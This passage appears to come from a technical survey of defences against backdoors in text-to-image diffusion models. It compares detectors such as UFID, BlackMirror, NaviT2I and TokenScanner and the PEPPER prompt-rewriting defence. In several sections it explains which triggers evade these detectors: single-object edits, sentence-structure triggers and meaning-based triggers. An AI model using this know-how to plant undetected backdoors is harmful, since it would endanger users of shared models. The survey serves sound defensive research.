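A detector can rank prompts well and still miss every backdoored one. Suppose FTT measured spreads of 3.0 to 3.8 for backdoored prompts and 4.2 to 5.0 for benign ones. Its AUROC would be 100%, but its recall and F1 score would be zero because no spread falls below its threshold of 2.5.

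In the DAA tests, CDA had an AUROC of 81.5% on IBA but an F1 score of zero, so it caught none of the backdoored prompts. FTT ranked the prompts better, but its F1 score of 0.71% means it caught only about one backdoored prompt in 280. If FTT's scores followed bell curves of equal width, the best threshold for IBA would have given an accuracy of about 87%.

UFID's results on VillanDiffusion show how much the threshold can change a score. UFID ranked the prompts almost perfectly in both the DAA and SET tests, but Wang and colleagues measured an F1 score of 65.7%, BlackMirror's developers measured 90.9%, and Xu and colleagues, who tested it alongside GrainPS, measured 98.4%. The 65.7% must come from a threshold that was too strict. With that ranking, a lenient threshold would have caught practically every backdoored prompt, and the F1 score could not have fallen below 66.7%, the score for flagging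 every prompt.

Wang and colleagues set UFID's threshold at a similarity of 0.776, using 3,000 benign prompts from DiffusionDB, and in their tests it missed about half of the backdoored prompts. In the BlackMirror measurements, benign prompts averaged 0.817 on a VillanDiffusion model, so the same threshold would have flagged a benign prompt with average similarity.

Using benign prompts to set a separate threshold for each model reduces this problem if those prompts resemble the ones the detector will see later. NaviT2I does this with a rule that should give a false positive rate of about 11.5%. In the SET tests, it ranked Rickrolling prompts above benign ones almost perfectly, but its accuracy was 88.2%. Nearly all its errors must have been false alarms, which puts the false positive rate near 24%. BlackMirror reports a false positive rate of 10% for the same detector and attack.

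### False alarms when triggers are rare

The original T2IShield tests report precision and recall but not the false positive rate. Since the test sets contained equal numbers of backdoored and benign prompts, it can be calculated. If R is recall and F is the false positive rate, precision on such a set is P = R / (R + F), so

F = R · (1 − P) / P

CDA had a precision of 96.6% and a recall of 85.8% on Rickrolling, which gives a false positive rate of about 3%. FTT had a precision of 66.1% and a recall of 95.8% on VillanDiffusion, which gives a false positive rate of about 49%.

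In real use, only a small share π of the prompts would contain a trigger. The number of false alarms for each backdoored prompt caught is then

F · (1 − π) / (R · π)

If one prompt in 1,000 is backdoored, CDA raises about 35 false alarms for each backdoored prompt it detects, and FTT raises about 510. The table shows the same calculation for results from several teams. The rates are averages over several attacks, except in the first two rows.

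| Detector | Tests | Recall | False positive rate | False alarms per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDA, Rickrolling | T2IShield | 85.8% | 3.0% | 35 |
| FTT, VillanDiffusion | T2IShield | 95.8% | 49.1% | 510 |
| GrainPS | GrainPS | 91.0% | 8.1% | 89 |
| GrainPS | TokenScanner | 36.9% | 11.1% | 301 |
| SET | TokenScanner | 52.2% | 8.4% | 161 |
| NaviT2I | BlackMirror | 84.8% | 9.3% | 109 |
| BlackMirror | BlackMirror | 95.4% | 15.1% | 158 |
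| UFID | BlackMirror | 79.6% | 48.8% | 613 |
| T2IShield | BlackMirror | 43.2% | 45.3% | 1,048 |

In T2IShield's last row, the detector did worse than random flagging because it flagged benign prompts slightly more often than backdoored ones. BlackMirror also lists results for GrainPS, but these nearly match the figures from Xu and colleagues, so they are probably not from a new test.

Even a very accurate detector would raise many false alarms. NDDL was 99.0% accurate on BadT2I. If its errors were split evenly between missed triggers and false alarms, it would raise about ten false alarms for each trigger it caught.

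To bring this down to one, a detector with 90% recall would need a false positive rate of about 0.09%. If a detector raises no false alarms on n benign prompts, its true false positive rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.09% therefore requires more than 3,300 benign prompts with no false alarms. The SET and NaviT2I tests used 500 benign prompts per attack, and the NDDL tests used 1,000.

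### Detectors that see only the images

Customers of a hosted image service have no white-box access, so they need a detector that works from the pictures alone. UFID, which Guan and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, compares every pair of images generated from variations of the prompt, or 105 pairs for 15 variations. It treats the images as points in a network, with stronger links between more similar images, and flags the prompt if the links are too strong overall.

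Comparing generated images works when a trigger forces the same picture every time. BlackMirror reports an average similarity of 0.945 for VillanDiffusion prompts and 0.817 for benign ones. For a BadT2I backdoor that turns dogs into cats and changes nothing else, the averages were 0.757 for backdoored prompts and 0.748 for benign ones.

BlackMirror, released in March 2026, looks for the part of the image that does not match the prompt. A language model lists the objects in the prompt, and a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, lists the objects in the image. The second model makes five lists, and only objects that appear in at least three count. For example, given the prompt "a beautiful cat walking among people", a model backdoored with EvilEdit draws a zebra instead of the cat. BlackMirror marks the people as safe because they are in both the prompt and the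 image, and marks the cat and the zebra as suspicious because each is in only one.

A mismatch alone proves little, because image models often add or omit things. BlackMirror therefore removes some of the safe objects from the prompt and generates five new images. If the zebra still appears in response to "a beautiful cat walking", the trigger is probably responsible, whereas an accidental tree would tend to disappear. For each new object o, BlackMirror asks whether each image contains it and averages the probability pᵢ(o) that the vision-language model gives to "yes":

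s(o) = (1/N) · Σᵢ pᵢ(o)

N is the number of new images. For a lost object, BlackMirror averages 1 − pᵢ(o) instead. It flags the prompt if the highest score exceeds 0.999, so every value in the average must be close to 1. For example, four values of 0.9999 and one of 0.99 average 0.998, which is below the threshold. BlackMirror uses separate questions to check for a pasted-in patch and an unrequested style.

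| Attack | UFID recall | UFID false positive rate | BlackMirror recall | BlackMirror false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, object | 76.0% | 52.0% | 90.0% | 14.3% |
| EvilEdit | 66.7% | 37.9% | 85.7% | 10.3% |
| Personalization | 73.9% | 51.9% | 95.7% | 0.0% |
| Rickrolling, object | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 4.0% |
| VillanDiffusion | 83.3% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 28.1% |
| BadT2I, patch | 84.0% | 60.0% | 96.0% | 16.0% |
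| Rickrolling, style | 64.5% | 68.4% | 100.0% | 20.0% |
| BadT2I, style | 88.0% | 60.0% | 96.0% | 28.0% |

BlackMirror did better than UFID on every attack except VillanDiffusion, where UFID raised no false alarms. Removing the step that generates new images raised BlackMirror's average false positive rate from 15.1% to 93.1%. The vision-language model alone does not explain the results, since querying it directly gave an average F1 score of 69.3%, compared with 89.5% for the full method.

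The percentages are based on few prompts. The BlackMirror paper describes generating 200 prompts for each backdoor, but BlackMirror's figures all fit tests of 50. On EvilEdit, for example, it caught 18 of 21 backdoored prompts and wrongly flagged 3 of 29 benign ones. With so few benign prompts, the true false positive rate could be from about 2% to 27%. T2IShield's figures fit a different mixture, with 35 backdoored and 15 benign prompts for several attacks, so the detectors were not all tested on the same prompts.

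The team also counted a prompt as benign if it contained a trigger but the attack failed. This favours detectors that judge images over those that recognise triggers. If half of the 50 VillanDiffusion prompts contained the trigger, as the developers describe, 7 of the 32 "benign" prompts were failed attacks, and a detector that flagged every prompt containing a trigger and no others would have a false positive rate of 22%.

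The 0.999 threshold also gave the best balance on the attacks in the main results, so those results are somewhat optimistic. In a second test with different targets, BlackMirror's average F1 score was almost the same, at 88.5%, but it caught only 52% of the BadT2I prompts that turned a motorbike into a bike. Its language model treats two objects as the same if their names are synonyms or one is a kind of the other, so it may have accepted "bike" as another word for "motorbike".

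BlackMirror and UFID are slow because they generate several images for each prompt. On two RTX 3090 cards, BlackMirror took 25.5 seconds per prompt and UFID took 24.0. In the DAA tests, on an RTX 4090, UFID took 47.2 seconds with 15 images, while DAA-I took 0.32 seconds.

An operator with white-box access could save most of this time by running BlackMirror only on prompts that a faster detector has flagged. If NaviT2I and BlackMirror made independent errors at the average rates in the BlackMirror tests, together they would catch about 81% of backdoored prompts and wrongly flag 1.4% of benign ones. If one prompt in 1,000 were backdoored, that would mean about 17 false alarms for each backdoored prompt caught, compared with 109 for NaviT2I alone. But the errors may not be independent, and none of these teams tested the combination.

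### The lack of a shared test

Nearly all of these comparisons come from papers that introduce a new detector, and in the DAA, SET, NaviT2I and NDDL papers, the new detector has the best average score. Scores often fall when another team tests the detector, as SET's did in Liu and Zhang's tests. NaviT2I's average AUROC was 96.3% in its developers' tests and 85.0% in the SET paper.

The BackdoorDM benchmark could remove some of these differences by giving teams the same attacks. BlackMirror used the benchmark's versions of Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion and Personalization, but with its own prompts and its own way of counting failed attacks, so its scores are still not directly comparable with those of other studies. A fair comparison would also need the same backdoored model files, benign prompts that match the backdoored ones in subject and length, and thresholds that each team fixes before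 seeing the attacks.

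## Backdoors and conditions the detectors miss

Some triggers barely change the values that a detector measures, and some models don't give the defender access to those values. Fairer tests would show more precisely which backdoors the detectors miss, but wouldn't remove either limitation.

### Backdoors that change one object

Xu and colleagues compared the attention maps of a clean prompt with those of prompts containing "beautiful cat" and other triggers. Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion produced the assimilation that T2IShield detects. The maps for EvilEdit and Personalization looked like the clean ones, except that "beautiful cat" corresponded to the attacker's target.

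These maps look normal because they show where a word affects the picture, not what it adds there. Suppose "cat" has an attention weight of 0.5 in the region where the animal's head is forming. If EvilEdit has given "cat" the value vector of a zebra, a zebra's head appears there, but the weight can still be 0.5. The words "walking among people" keep their usual maps because the people are still in the picture.

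FTT averages over all the tokens, which weakens the trace of a trigger that changes only one token's map. That map accounts for about an eighth of the score in a prompt of eight tokens, and about a fortieth in a prompt of 40.

The best remedy is to examine the keys and values word by word and compare them with those of a clean model. GrainPS works word by word but has no clean model to compare with, whereas TS-I does both. If the tampering has added ΔW_K and ΔW_V to the key and value matrices, TS-I gives a token with vector h the score

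‖ΔW_K h‖ · ‖ΔW_V h‖

It takes the median over the cross-attention layers, and the highest-scoring token again sets the prompt's score. Liu and Zhang report that it caught 99.6% of EvilEdit prompts, with a false positive rate of 6.2%.

The comparison requires the exact model the attacker started from. With a complete model of unknown origin, the defender may not know which clean version to subtract. But a LoRA file contains only the weight changes, ΔW, so the defender can read them directly.

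### Triggers without an odd word

IBA's sentence-structure trigger gives a word-by-word detector nothing to single out, and NaviT2I caught only 37.8% of these prompts in Liu and Zhang's tests.

The attack still has to change the text embedding, however, and TS-I, which uses a clean encoder for comparison, caught all the IBA prompts with a false positive rate of 2.4%. Without a clean encoder, a defender could reorder the sentence while keeping its meaning and check whether the picture changes completely. But this requires generating a second image, and it only works if the new sentence avoids the trigger structure, which the defender doesn't know.

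A trigger can also be a meaning that many different wordings share. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* showed that differently worded prompts with the same meaning can reliably activate one backdoor and largely evade existing prompt-level detectors. A list of forbidden words cannot cover every way of expressing an idea, and a prompt may still activate the backdoor after one of its words is replaced with a synonym.

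Comparing the suspicious model with a clean copy worked here too. TS-I, which does this, caught all of these prompts in Liu and Zhang's tests, while none of the other five detectors, which don't, caught more than 35%.

### Harmless prompts that look abnormal

The makers of LoRA files often choose an activation word that calls up the character or style the file adds. This word resembles a trigger because the file has learned to respond strongly to it. Liu and Zhang included activation words in the benign prompts when they tested TS-I on LoRA files. TS-I caught only 69.0% of the backdoored prompts for the object version of MasqLoRA and 75.6% for the style version. They attribute the lower rates to the activation words, which raised the benign scores and left less contrast with the trigger. Omitting these words from the reference prompts would lower the threshold, but the detector would then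 probably flag benign prompts that contain them.

Other legitimate words could cause similar problems. An artist's name can change the brushwork across a whole picture, so removing it might produce the large change that NaviT2I associates with a trigger. A rare surname may split into several meaningless fragments, whose attention maps may differ from those of common words. GrainPS uses a grammar program to identify nouns and BERT to judge their meaning, and both would need to support the user's language.

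The papers on these detectors do not appear to report separate false positive rates for rare words, personal names, artistic styles or languages other than English. The tests of GrainPS, SET and TS-I used MS-COCO captions as benign prompts, and these mostly describe everyday scenes in plain English. NDDL's tests used real users' prompts, but the overall false positive rate on a random sample can still hide a high rate for a small group of prompts. If ten of 1,000 benign prompts were in Polish and the detector flagged all ten, they would add only one percentage point to the overall rate.

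There is some evidence that normal generation follows a common pattern. Li and colleagues, who developed NDDL, measured how much the attention, the latent representation and the predicted noise changed between steps for 1,000 benign prompts. Most curves closely resembled the average, even though the prompts' subjects varied widely. This supports learning a normal pattern for each model, but unusual benign prompts could still deviate from it.

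Heavy fine-tuning can also change what is normal for a model. Wang and colleagues suggest this is why DAA did slightly worse on Realistic Vision V6. They knew that the text encoder in that test contained a backdoor, and they did not measure how often DAA would flag harmless prompts on a range of clean, heavily fine-tuned models.

A defender can collect reference prompts from the service's own users and check the false positive rate separately for each language and type of request. Running the same prompt through a clean model also helps, because a rare name should look unusual in both models, while a trigger should look unusual only in the backdoored one. For a fine-tuned model, this comparison requires a clean version with the same fine-tuning, which may not exist.

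### Models that mix text and image attention

Most of the evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, where the queries come from the image and the keys and values come from the text. Stable Diffusion 3.5 instead uses joint attention, which puts text tokens and image regions into a single sequence. Each has its own query, key and value and can attend to all the others.

With 256 image regions and eight text tokens, joint attention produces a 264 × 264 table, compared with 256 × 8 in a U-Net. A defender can still extract the part that shows how much each region attends to each text token, but its rows no longer add up to one. One region might put 30% of its attention on the text and another only 10%, with the rest going to other regions. The maps can therefore vary in strength for reasons unrelated to a trigger, and a threshold chosen for a U-Net, such as FTT's, no longer means the same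 thing.

The text tokens also attend to the image and to each other, so their vectors change across layers and steps. A trigger could alter the vector for "people" through attention between tokens, and the later attention map for "people" could still look normal. GrainPS assumes that the keys and values depend only on the prompt, which is no longer true after the first layer. DAA relies on one EOS token that summarises the prompt, whereas Stable Diffusion 3.5 combines three text encoders and feeds the CLIP summaries into the network outside the attention layers.

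Some measurements work with either kind of attention. Li and colleagues use entropy to describe how concentrated a row of attention weights is:

H = −Σₙ aₙ log aₙ

Here aₙ is the weight on item n. H is zero when one item has all the weight and about 2.08 when eight items share it equally. The formula works for any row of weights that add up to one, so the items can be words, image regions or both. Li and colleagues apply their attention measures to the joint weights in Stable Diffusion 3.5, although NDDL was less accurate there than on the U-Net models. NaviT2I avoids the problem by using the layers' outputs.

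Some models that replace the U-Net with a transformer, including PixArt-α, Hunyuan-DiT and SANA, keep separate cross-attention layers, so they still have cross-attention maps. Results from them are useful evidence about newer models but do not show how a method performs with joint attention.

### Models with hidden internals

Customers of a hosted image service cannot read the model's internals, so their simplest check is to measure how well the picture matches the prompt. Li and colleagues, who developed BlackMirror, tried this with CLIP. On average, it caught 71.9% of the backdoored prompts but also flagged 42.5% of the benign ones. A single similarity score can miss a change to one object.

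BlackMirror's object-by-object comparison is the best answer so far, but it assumes that the attack changes an object or adds a patch or a style. A backdoor that made every doctor a man might pass all three checks, because the prompt and the image would both contain a doctor. The method also depends on how well the vision-language model recognises what is in the image, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

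On average, the vision-language model has only about three suspicious items to check per prompt, which it can do quickly. But a customer who pays per image would pay about six times as much for every prompt checked, because of the five extra images.

### Scanning an add-on before use

All of these methods work only once a backdoored prompt arrives. The full version of TokenScanner instead scans a LoRA file before anyone uses it. LoRA files make up much of what people share. Liu and Zhang cite a June 2026 examination of 10,000 image-generation checkpoints by Hugging Face, in which more than 70% were based on LoRA.

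Their method relies on repetition. The more often a trigger appears in the attacker's training prompts, the more strongly the finished file tends to respond to it. To explain why, Liu and Zhang consider the matrix ΔW that the LoRA file adds to a key or value matrix. Each training prompt that contains the trigger changes ΔW by −ηδᵢhᵢᵀ, where η is the learning rate, δᵢ is the training signal and hᵢ is the trigger's vector in that prompt. If that vector stays close to an average h̄, the changes add up to

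ΔW ≈ −η (Σᵢ δᵢ) h̄ᵀ

and the response to any word w is

ΔW h(w) ≈ −η (Σᵢ δᵢ) · (h̄ᵀ h(w))

The last factor is the dot product of the word's vector and the trigger's vector. If it is 1.0 for the trigger, 0.8 for a closely related word and 0.1 for an unrelated one, their responses are in the ratio 10 to 8 to 1. The derivation assumes that the context changes the trigger's vector only moderately and that the training signals do not cancel out. The derivation also applies to a harmless activation word that appears throughout the training prompts, so a strong response alone does not prove that a file is malicious.

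TokenScanner puts every token in the tokenizer's vocabulary into four simple templates, such as "a photo of" followed by the token. It scores each token much as TS-I does, combining the results from the four templates.

TokenScanner judges changes to the U-Net by dividing the sum of the five highest token scores by the sum of the twenty highest. This ratio is 0.25 if all twenty scores are equal, and 50/65, or 0.77, if five tokens score 10 and the other fifteen score 1. Using the highest score instead would have caught more backdoors, but that score also grows with the amount of training data, so a harmless file trained on a lot of data could look suspicious. For changes to the text encoder, TokenScanner does use the highest token score, which is the furthest any token's vector moves.

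TokenScanner compares these results with those of 200 benign LoRA files and flags a new file if it ranks at or above their 90th percentile. Liu and Zhang had to train 60 of the 200 themselves because few people publish LoRA files that change only the text encoder.

In a test on 840 backdoored files and 840 popular public ones, TokenScanner caught 96.5% of the backdoored files and wrongly flagged 11.0% of the public ones. The true trigger, or part of it, was the highest-ranked token in 89.4% of cases and among the top five in 99.4%. Results were weakest for VillanDiffusion, where the scanner caught 80.0% of the files, though a trigger token was still among the top five in 98.3% of cases.

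Liu and Zhang also tested whether TokenScanner had merely learned to recognise how the attackers trained their files. For six of the seven attack settings, they trained 120 benign files with the same configuration but without the backdoor objective. TokenScanner flagged none of them. Its threshold would allow about 10% to be flagged, so these files evidently scored lower than typical public ones. The public files are therefore the better guide to false alarms in practice.

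If one LoRA file in 100 were backdoored, scanning 10,000 files would catch about 97 of the 100 malicious ones and flag about 1,080 harmless ones. That is about 11 false alarms for each correct flag, but someone can investigate a flag by generating images with the five suggested words. Each file also needs only one scan, rather than one check per prompt. A scan takes about 0.4 seconds if the file changes only the U-Net and 3.4 seconds if it also changes the text encoder, not counting the time to load the model and prepare stored values. At the slower speed, scanning 10,000 files would take a little over nine hours.

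The method also worked on Hunyuan-DiT and SANA, except with one password-like trigger that raised the scores of more than 900 related tokens. Suppose 900 tokens scored 10 and every other token scored 1. The sum of the top five scores divided by the sum of the top twenty would be 0.25, the same as if no token stood out. Liu and Zhang solved this by comparing the top 1,000 with the top 4,000, which gives 0.75 in this example. But the wider comparison would miss a trigger that affected only a few tokens, since five tokens with a score of 10 would raise the result only from 0.25 to 0.26. A defender might need both comparisons, which would produce more false alarms.

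A trigger that covers a range of related meanings could spread its effect in the same way. Triggers based on sentence structure pose a different problem, because the four templates never produce most sentence patterns. The seven attack settings in the main test included neither kind of trigger.

### Rewriting every prompt

*PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence in which a language model rewrites every prompt before it reaches the image model, without first checking whether the prompt is suspicious. The new wording should lead to a similar picture without activating a backdoor. The defence requires no access to the image model's internals, so it can be used with a hosted service.

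Replacing a trigger with ordinary synonyms is not enough to stop the attack. Changing the trigger "beautiful cat" to "pretty neko" still produced the attacker's zebra. PEPPER therefore uses words that differ in meaning but describe something that looks similar, such as "beige beverage" for a latte. It also lengthens the prompt slightly with a few unobtrusive details, because some triggers have less influence in longer prompts. In a test with another EvilEdit trigger, the attack succeeded every time after synonym replacement, but only 1% of the time after PEPPER.

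The main tests used Stable Diffusion and 100 MS-COCO captions, with GPT-4.1 as the rewriter. The table shows seven of the nine triggers. The success rates come from CLIP, whose results matched the majority of three human judges on 99% of 200 sampled images. The last two columns give the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) for clean captions, where lower is better.

| Attack and trigger | Success without PEPPER | Success with PEPPER | FID without PEPPER | FID with PEPPER |
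|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, Odia letter | 50% | 0% | 23.4 | 31.8 |
| Rickrolling, Armenian letter | 67% | 0% | 23.4 | 31.8 |
| VillanDiffusion, "latte coffee" | 100% | 81% | 27.2 | 35.8 |
| VillanDiffusion, "sks" | 43% | 3% | 28.7 | 36.4 |
| Personalization, "beautiful car" | 30% | 0% | 22.7 | 32.1 |
| EvilEdit, "beautiful cat" | 2% | 3% | 23.7 | 32.1 |
| EvilEdit, "mb pen" | 0% | 1% | 24.0 | 32.5 |

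The Rickrolling results are a weak test of PEPPER, since a character filter would also remove both letters. The EvilEdit results barely test it, because the attack hardly worked on these prompts even without PEPPER. Chew and colleagues attribute the attack's weakness to the length of the prompts. If M words share the attention equally, a trigger word receives 1/M of it, which is 20% in a five-word prompt and 5% in a twenty-word prompt.

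Another reason may be that each prompt was an unrelated caption with the trigger added to the end. One prompt described a person on a bed and ended with "beautiful cat". If the model leaves the cat out of the image, it can't turn the cat into a zebra.

Short prompts such as "a photo of beautiful cat" are a harder test. Without a defence, EvilEdit succeeded on them every time. PEPPER reduced the success rate to 32% for the trigger "beautiful cat" and 1% for "mb pen", but it stayed at 100% for "latte coffee". In one case, PEPPER rewrote "latte coffee" as a creamy, caramel-coloured drink of steamed milk, which may still be close enough to a latte to activate the backdoor.

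PEPPER can also change what the user asked for. It rewrote "a photo of beautiful car" as a description of a gleaming metallic chariot. When the prompt was "a photo of sks", the language model apparently treated the meaningless trigger as the name of a rifle and described a collection of guns on a workbench. FID rose by about 8 to 10 points in the main tests and by more on some short prompts. Chew and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to small differences in style, but FID compares whole sets of images, so it does not measure whether each user got the intended picture.

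Rewriting also requires a call to a language model for every prompt, although the model can be small. With Qwen3-8B, an open model, doing the rewriting, the trigger "latte coffee" succeeded 74% of the time and no other trigger exceeded 24%. Chew and colleagues do not report how long the rewriting takes.

When PEPPER was combined with UFID, GPT-4o detected no successful attacks on short prompts. However, CLIP still detected the EvilEdit target in 30% of the "beautiful cat" images, the hardest case.

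Rewriting prompts might disrupt the sentence structure that IBA relies on, but Chew and colleagues did not test that attack or triggers defined by meaning. Rewriting could also disable legitimate activation words. Someone who has taught a model to draw their own dog in response to a made-up word needs that word to reach the model unchanged. If the operator exempts such words from rewriting, a trigger that matches one of them will also get through.
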